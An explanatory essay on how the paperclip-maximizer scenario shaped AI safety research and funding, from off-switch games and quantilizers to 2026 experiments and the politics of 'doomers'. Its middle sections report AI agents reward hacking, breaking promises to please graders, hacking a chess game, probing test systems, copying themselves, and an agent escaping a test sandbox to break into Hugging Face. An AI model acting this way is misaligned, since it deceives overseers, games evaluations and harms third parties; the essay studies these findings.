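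Later papers dropped some of the game's assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the human may each see only part of the situation. The robot can still safely defer to a perfectly rational human who knows everything, but hidden information gives it new reasons to disable the switch. For example, it may expect the human to stop a useful action because the human doesn't know something the robot knows.

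*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) then showed that a small set of separate utilities, including one for keeping the switch working, guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of that game. This is the strongest positive result in this line of research, but it assumes that developers can give a machine exactly the utilities they choose. Nobody knows how to do that reliably for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

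The maximizer scenario was not the only source of this work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing discussed keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." The scenario and the theory behind it added a reason why the machine might interfere with the switch.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, tried to make the machine less extreme rather than deferential. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced Taylor's idea with a more ordinary maximizer, a program that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Such a program goes wrong because it picks the action that scores highest on a measure that omits something people care about. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from a group of good actions.

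A quantilizer starts from a "base distribution", such as the actions a sensible human trader might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and chooses among those in proportion to their original probabilities. With 10,000 equally likely actions and *q* set at 1%, it would choose at random from the best 100. If the top-ranked action would crash the market, a maximizer would certainly take it, but the quantilizer would take it only one time in a hundred.

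The method limits expected harm. Discarding all but the top fraction *q* makes any remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So if actions from the base distribution cause an expected harm of *C*, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most *C*/*q*. If the human trader does an average of $1 of unnoticed damage per decision, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% does at most $100 on average. The bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of, as long as the harm cannot be negative.

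A hundredfold increase in risk may still be too much. If a human trader had one chance in a million of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer could have one chance in 10,000, and it might make thousands of decisions. Raising *q* makes the quantilizer safer but less useful. The quantilizer also cannot choose a brilliant plan that the base distribution does not contain, which rules out much of what people would want from a superintelligence.

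Later researchers adapted the idea for machines that learn from demonstrations by having them imitate only the highest-scoring examples. A similar guarantee applies to the common practice of having a large language model generate several answers and keeping the best. Keeping the best of ten, for example, makes any particular answer at most ten times as likely. But engineers use this method mainly because it gives better answers, and they would probably have found it without Taylor or the maximizer scenario.

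### Power-seeking theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version of the argument, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward. The theorems apply to simplified worlds with certain symmetries, where one choice keeps more options open than another.

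In the simplest case, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue and choose among three others. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, three quarters put the highest reward on an outcome the machine can reach only by continuing. If continuing offers a thousand outcomes instead of three, the share rises to more than 99.9%. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown, even though hardly any of them explicitly reward survival.

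Turner and colleagues proved a result about "most" goals in this counting sense, but developers do not choose goals at random. The theorems also describe optimal policies, whereas training produces systems whose behaviour earned high rewards during training and may be quite different elsewhere. Turner later said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper. He thought optimal policies were a poor guide to trained systems, and that the theorems had helped persuade people of more than they proved.

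He still stood by a 2022 follow-up paper, which extended the result to many kinds of non-optimal decision-making, provided that someone could redirect them towards a wide range of goals. But he warned people not to cite even this paper as proof that real trained systems seek power. The mathematics still holds, but the most direct evidence about real systems now comes from experiments on them.

### *Concrete Problems* without the catastrophe

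In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three of the six worked at Google, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

| Problem | What might go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
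| Reward hacking | It covers a mess instead of cleaning it, because it earns rewards when it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away something valuable, because people cannot check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first two problems closely resemble the paperclip scenario, but a system doesn't need to be superintelligent to break a vase, and researchers could already test all five problems on existing systems. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the public discussion of extreme scenarios, but thought that people could study accidents productively without them and that bringing them in could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. Their five problems did not include resistance to shutdown.

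Engineers had run into some of these problems before anyone wrote about paperclips. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a computer program to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady oscillating signal. One resulting design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Research on reward hacking could therefore have started without the maximizer scenario. It is much harder to imagine work on corrigibility, quantilizers and the power-seeking theorems without it, because each begins with an ideal maximizer that nobody had built.

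Work on scalable oversight soon affected real products. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano (another of the six) and others trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing people two short clips and asking which looked better, so nobody had to write down what a good backflip was. Later versions of this method became a standard way to train chatbots. Reward hacking remained possible, because a system can learn to give wrong answers that people like. Developers were still testing for this in 2026.

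Research on side effects also influenced the study of shutdown. Turner had worked on penalties that discourage a machine from changing what it could achieve later, and *Core Safety Values* adapts that idea in one of its utility functions.

Scalable oversight can be described without the catastrophe, but it was only slightly better known than instrumental convergence. In Field's survey, 58% of experts had never heard of it or knew only the term, compared with 63% for instrumental convergence. Some of that 58% may well have used human feedback to train a model without knowing that safety researchers had a name for the problem.

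## Did the maximizer scenario aim research at the wrong danger?

The maximizer scenario misled researchers about the kind of machine they would face, but less about how it would misbehave. It assumes a single machine with a permanent goal that its programmers wrote, and nobody builds AI systems that way. But it also describes a machine that does harm in pursuit of a harmless goal, which AI systems now do fairly often on a small scale. In the best-documented cases, the goal is a good score on a test.

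### Services instead of an agent

Drexler had spent years trying to replace the picture of roaming nanobots with that of a desktop factory, and he later tried something similar for AI. In 2019, while working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, he published a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that people were wrong to picture advanced AI as one agent pursuing one goal. Companies build AI systems for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and the task ends when the system delivers a result or uses up its time and budget. Drexler called such systems services. He expected engineers to automate more and more of their own work until they could develop a service for almost any task, including developing new services. Together, the services could then do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any of them needing a long-term goal.

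If Drexler is right, designers can build AI without the paperclip machine's open-ended goal, much as they can build replicators that can't get materials and energy from the natural environment. This would not make AI safe, because people could still use AI services to do harm.

Drexler also argued, against a common view, that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not value reward. In this kind of training, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The reward is, in his view, a signal for shaping the system.

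Experts are divided over whether to think of AI as a tool or as an agent. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Academics rated the claim about turning AIs off at 2.93 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The safety researchers' average was 1.29, though there were only about ten of them.

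Drexler's forecast has only partly held up so far. There are many separate AI systems, and no single one runs everything. But companies have given large language models tools and let them work for long periods as agents, presumably because customers want whole jobs done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes teams of such agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance. Their tasks are usually limited, as Drexler expected, but an agent may still take far-reaching actions to complete a limited task.

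### Filters and misuse

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions have to change before they can use it well. They find the paperclip machine implausible because it would have to be clever enough to take over the world yet unable to work out what its owners meant. They argue that a machine would have to do well at smaller jobs before anyone let it control something important, and one that took instructions so literally would fail at them.

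Narayanan and Kapoor think the more serious dangers come from how people deploy and misuse AI. They doubt that training a model to refuse bad requests will stop misuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rather strengthen downstream defences, such as the filters that catch fraudulent emails whoever wrote them.

Their objection is strong if the machine misunderstands its instructions, but much weaker if the machine understands them and has learned to pursue a different goal, because it could then pass the early tests.

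El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, went further and called the fear of extinction an ideological distraction. He separated observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argued that attention to the speculative risks diverts money and regulation from the observable ones and lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety. But he did not measure how much money had been diverted, or show that it would otherwise have gone to the observable risks.

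Safety testing in 2026 still appears to take misuse seriously. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December, covers 54 models in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but only 20 in its test of whether AI agents cheat. One company's choices cannot represent the whole field, and the tracker does not cover jobs or economic power, so it provides no evidence about research on those topics.

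El Louadi also saw sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes, as evidence against the maximizer scenario, because it showed too much deference rather than cold pursuit of a goal. But sycophancy could have the same cause as cheating, since flattery can also earn high ratings in training.

### A goal that nobody wrote

In Bostrom's story, programmers write the machine's goal, but nobody writes a goal into a large language model. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Its behavior depends heavily on the instructions it is given, so the same model can argue for a tax cut in one conversation and against it in the next. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing such a model through the many computations, or cognitive patterns, that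 influence its actions. Particular contexts activate these patterns, and training makes some more influential than others. A model that works like this may have no single utility function for engineers to adjust, which would make much of the mathematics of corrigibility hard to apply.

In the popular paperclip story, an AI obeys a careless order. This is close to the legend of King Midas, which *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses to introduce badly specified rewards. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and the wish destroys his food and his daughter. More careful wording would have saved Midas, but it would not prevent the danger Yudkowsky had in mind, which is an AI with a goal that nobody chose.

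Such a goal can arise because training selects behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin. The system learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin. The paper also mentions a pneumonia-diagnosis program that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

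*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined how a trait can spread in this way when the reward never mentions it. The paper uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In an invented example, half of a model's answers begin with a compliment. Compliments don't affect the score, but these answers also happen to be more careful, so they earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. If training then reproduces each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, the share with compliments rises from 50% to about 58% after one round. In a simulation with a trait of this kind, the equation tracked its spread very closely. The trait could not spread if no answers had it to begin with.

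A habit of giving compliments is very different from a goal that an AI would try to stop its developers from changing. These results support Yudkowsky's account of how an unwanted goal could arise, but not his expectation that the goal would be as alien as making molecular squiggles.

### How training can teach a model to please its grader

Large language models have often learned to aim for whatever their grader rewards, a goal much less alien than the maximizer's. An automatic grader might score a program by running tests on it. A model that does what its developers intended will then usually write the same program, and receive the same reward, as a model that works out what the grader rewards. When the grader has a flaw, the model that targets the grader scores higher, so training favours it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking. A model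 can also earn high rewards without representing the grader at all, so they define reward-seeking by whether a model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes.

They tested for it at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained only the model's abilities and included no safety training. From each stage they made two copies and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

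| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The reversal matters because a model might otherwise infer one party's wishes from another's. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues tested a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders. It adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, reasoning that the leaders would want to obey the law. Making the grader's preferences conflict with the leaders' removes this explanation. Højmark and colleagues also put the preferences into training documents instead of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test.

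The late model sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later in the run sided more with the grader, even on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular.

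These were intermediate versions of o3, without the safety training a released model would get, and the tests covered only coding. The result also may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. One failed replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

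Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to study when training produces reward-seeking. Their framework separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can measure each one. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards on every kind of test, unlike a trick that works on only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

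When a system learns the wrong lesson, engineers usually add more varied examples, such as levels with the coin on the left. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will do well on the new examples too, so adding them is less likely to help. It may also do well on safety tests, because those have graders as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's early tests would therefore catch a model that takes orders too literally, but they might miss one that predicts what the grader wants.

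### How often do models cheat?

Gray Swan has the most recent comparison of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the score and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

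| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Two of the leading developers have nearly eliminated cheating on these tasks. If their models behave the same way elsewhere, cheating is not an inevitable result of training powerful models. The low rates could also mean that some models recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

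Rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, each with three different prompts, and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. All but one model cheated. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the systems that ran the test. Soares and colleagues had expected rules against deception to fail in the same way.

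A chess experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, is closer to the careless wish. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how the researchers told models to win against a chess engine too strong to beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the pieces' positions. The researchers had not said the win had to be fair, though most people would have assumed it.

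### Consistent failures and random ones

A maximizer is dangerous partly because it is consistent, since every action serves the same goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the errors of real models look like this. They used a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose three machines each have to make exactly 100 paperclips, and the error is the average squared difference from 100.

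| Output over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 130 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 or 140, equally often | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 70 or 130, equally often | 0 | 900 | 100% |

The machine that always makes 130 behaves as if it had a different goal, while the one that makes 70 or 130 is right on average but unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and repairing software. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer, since longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models'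 errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest. Averaging several answers reduced the randomness, but an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. One reason they gave is that, of all the systems that change over time, almost none optimize for a fixed goal. This argument has the same weakness as Turner's theorems about "most" goals, because developers don't choose systems at random but put enormous effort into training them to achieve things.

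The measurements are also open to objections. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If a larger model cut its squared bias from 60 to 5 and its variance from 40 to 15, its error-incoherence would rise from 40% to 75%, even though both had fallen. Wrong answers are also weak evidence about a model's goals. A student who doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time while consistently wanting to pass the exam.

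Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit themselves. They chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they thought the training objective matched what developers wanted. They worry that when the two differ, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking occurs in that situation, and the o3 results, with promises broken in 87% of runs under one condition and 9% under the other, look much more like consistent errors. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position in between, describing current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly directed at performing well in training and tests.

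*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, tested models directly for instrumental convergence. They built a set of test tasks called InstrumentalEval and compared models such as OpenAI's o1, trained heavily with direct reinforcement learning, with models trained mainly on human feedback. In one case, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself without being asked. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its training, so comparing finished models cannot show what caused the behaviour. The o3 experiment is stronger evidence about training because it compared stages of a single training run.

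### Which parts of the scenario fit

Of the incidents reported so far, one in July 2026 comes closest to the paperclip story. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI agent run by OpenAI left a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. The agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to InternetUA, it was looking for the answers to the test. The agent had an ordinary goal and no apparent malice, and it attacked a company to get a better score. OpenAI had loosened the models' usual restrictions to test what they could do, so the incident does not show how often a product on sale would behave this way.

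Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, points out that some people see incompetent network security in such incidents, while others see models that are about to escape their creators' control. Both explanations can be true, since better security might have stopped the agent but would not have been needed if the agent had stayed within the test.

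The maximizer's fixed goal fits the behavior of real agents much less well. In experiments with more than 20,000 agents, Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Most copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected. A maximizer might copy a cheat that had succeeded, but copying a rejected one is a poor way to maximize a score. The agents seem to have been imitating one another at least as much as pursuing a goal.

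There is also little sign that current AI agents seek resources without limit, as the paperclip maximizer does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. The complaints are unverified, and an AI system sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness was the largest category, with 43.4% of the reports. Destructive actions made up 17.2%, reward hacking 6.0% and self-modification 0.7%. The absence of complaints about resource gathering is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because users might not notice a system doing it quietly. These agents were also far less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom described.

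The work on corrigibility and quantilizers therefore started from a machine that does not closely resemble the ones companies built. Researchers can now test its central question, though, which is what a system will do when obeying people would interfere with its goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the failures of 2026 better. Its cleaning robot, which covers up a mess to earn its reward, resembles an agent that steals the answers to a test much more than a paperclip maximizer does.

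## Did AI doom scenarios win or lose support for safety work?

AI doom scenarios have brought safety work far more money than they have cost it, mainly by persuading a few rich donors years before chatbots made the subject respectable. Most of the money came later, though, and the largest donor attributes its latest increases to faster progress in AI. Safety researchers lost some standing because of the scenarios, first among other computer scientists and then in Washington. The scenarios also contributed to the founding of a company that builds AI.

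### Bostrom's book and Musk's $10 million

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, eleven years after his paperclip paper. The book is dense and academic, but it became a *New York Times* best-seller (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

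Very few people worked on the problem then. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each. In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million for research grants to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit in Boston that would distribute them.

Bostrom's book doesn't fully explain Musk's gift. FLI's announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), credits an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk said he gave the money because leading researchers now agreed that safety mattered. FLI published the letter, so it had a reason to stress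 its influence, but the timing is consistent with its account. Musk had been publicly alarmed for months, and he made the gift once experts had vouched for the subject.

FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000. One grant went to Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, and three teams studied how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them. But FLI also funded work on explaining AI decisions, on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), £1 million went to Bostrom's institute and a similar centre at Cambridge. A new *Terminator* film opened that week, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complained that the *Terminator*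 scenario distracted people from the real issues.

Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became a far more important donor than Musk. In its 2015 case for the field, GiveWell retold Bostrom's examples of the paperclip factory and of an AI that turns the Solar System into computing hardware after being told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. GiveWell called the argument "highly speculative" but thought the stakes were large enough to justify preparing.

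GiveWell also gave weight to the open letter, though it was unsure whether the signatories had meant to endorse research on losing control of AI. It counted a deliberate endorsement as a reason to take the problem seriously, but it also counted a careless one as a reason for concern, because that would mean the experts weren't paying attention. Evidence that supports the same conclusion either way is weak, so GiveWell must have relied mostly on Bostrom's argument.

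### The fear that built OpenAI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also influenced people who went on to build AI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His argument resembled the paperclip maximizer. He wrote that a machine might harm people without wishing them ill, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm.

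Three months later Altman emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. By June Altman was proposing a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 1998, when he wanted to finish a superhuman AI before anyone developed nanotechnology.

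The public announcement in December was much calmer. OpenAI (2015) acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention extinction. Its backers had committed $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In the original text, OpenAI wanted AI distributed as widely "as is possible safely", but the copy now on its website has only "as possible". Conn (2015) reprinted the original wording in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review quoted it in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

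Musk gave a more dramatic account in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission. He testified that the company existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. He also said he wanted to avoid "a 'Terminator' outcome" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was bitter about losing a power struggle.

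The emails are better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them at the time and mostly for one another. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. He evidently felt the fear himself, but it also helped with recruitment. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's first employees, he reported that they felt they had "do the right thing" on their side. OpenAI did not rely on idealism alone, and also raised their pay by $100,000 a year.

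### Overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers found such fears silly. The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison on Quora, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, and added that nobody had landed on Mars yet.

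Ng thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, which looks much less plausible in 2026 than it did then. He also said he did not know how to work on the problem productively. This was a better objection, since much of the existing work concerned machines that did not yet exist. It became somewhat weaker a year later, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five problems that engineers could test on systems they already had.

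Ng argued against "evil" AI and "killer robots", but Bostrom's scenario contains neither. GiveWell had already complained that many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with negative emotions and ignored machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal. Some of the scorn for safety research was therefore aimed at the kind of machine in the *Terminator* films. Bostrom had chosen his example partly to get away from that kind of machine, but many of his critics evidently still had it in mind.

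The dismissals do not seem to have cost safety researchers much money. At a conference in March 2016, Ng said he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to join one (Fortune, 2016). Safety researchers also did not need his approval. Drexler had depended on Congress, which took advice from chemists like Smalley, but MIRI and Bostrom's institute could survive on a few private donors. The most important were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI.

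Depending on a few donors was risky for other reasons. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised large sums for work on catastrophic risks, collapsed amid fraud. The founder had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many AI safety donors had links to the movement. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, still says the label carries "a lot of baggage" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The fraud had nothing to do with stories about superintelligence, but it was an embarrassment for AI safety too.

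### One sentence about extinction

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. A week after GPT-4 came out, FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut such work down altogether. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. He said recent progress had changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people.

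On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Because the statement left out how AI might cause extinction, people who disagreed about that could easily sign it, including those who worried more about engineered viruses than about runaway machines.

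The sentence therefore owed less to any particular scenario than to the chatbots and the signatories' reputations. But the warnings of that spring probably affected policy. In April the British government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, to help Britain build and adopt them as well as to make them safe. By the autumn the government had turned the taskforce almost entirely towards safety, and in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. ChatGPT may explain why Britain set up the taskforce, but it explains less well why the taskforce's purpose changed within a few months, after the warnings.

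The number of people working on AI safety also grew, reaching about 1,100 in 2025 according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Between 2022 and 2025, technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, and people in non-technical work such as policy increased from 100 to 500. Governments had begun asking for advice, and jobs opened up for people who could give it.

Public attention was less durable. Wilson, who favours a mass movement on AI risk, complained in 2025 that the major media had mostly stopped discussing extinction. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, reporters covered it mainly as a corporate drama.

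### Does doom talk serve the companies?

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argued that doom talk suits technology companies and gets in the way of regulating harms such as biased decisions, and critics have repeated both charges ever since. El Louadi later added that doom talk paralyses the public, because people come to accept present harms to avoid a future apocalypse.

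There is little sign that talk of AI doom crowded out work on present harms in 2023, when any such effect should have shown up. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. An exception was Britain's international summit that month, where three of the four sessions on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe. Groups working on present harms might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but critics who say that money moved away from them have not shown where this happened.

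The charge about the companies is partly right. The founding of OpenAI shows that fear of AI can attract money and talented people to a company that builds it. It is less clear that companies used warnings of doom to get rules that suited them. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass casualties. A company that wanted fear of catastrophe to produce regulation should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI publicly opposed it and Anthropic gave an amended version lukewarm support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

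### The turn against "doomers"

By early 2025 "doomer" had become a term of abuse in American politics. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August that doomers had wrongly predicted a sudden leap to godlike machines.

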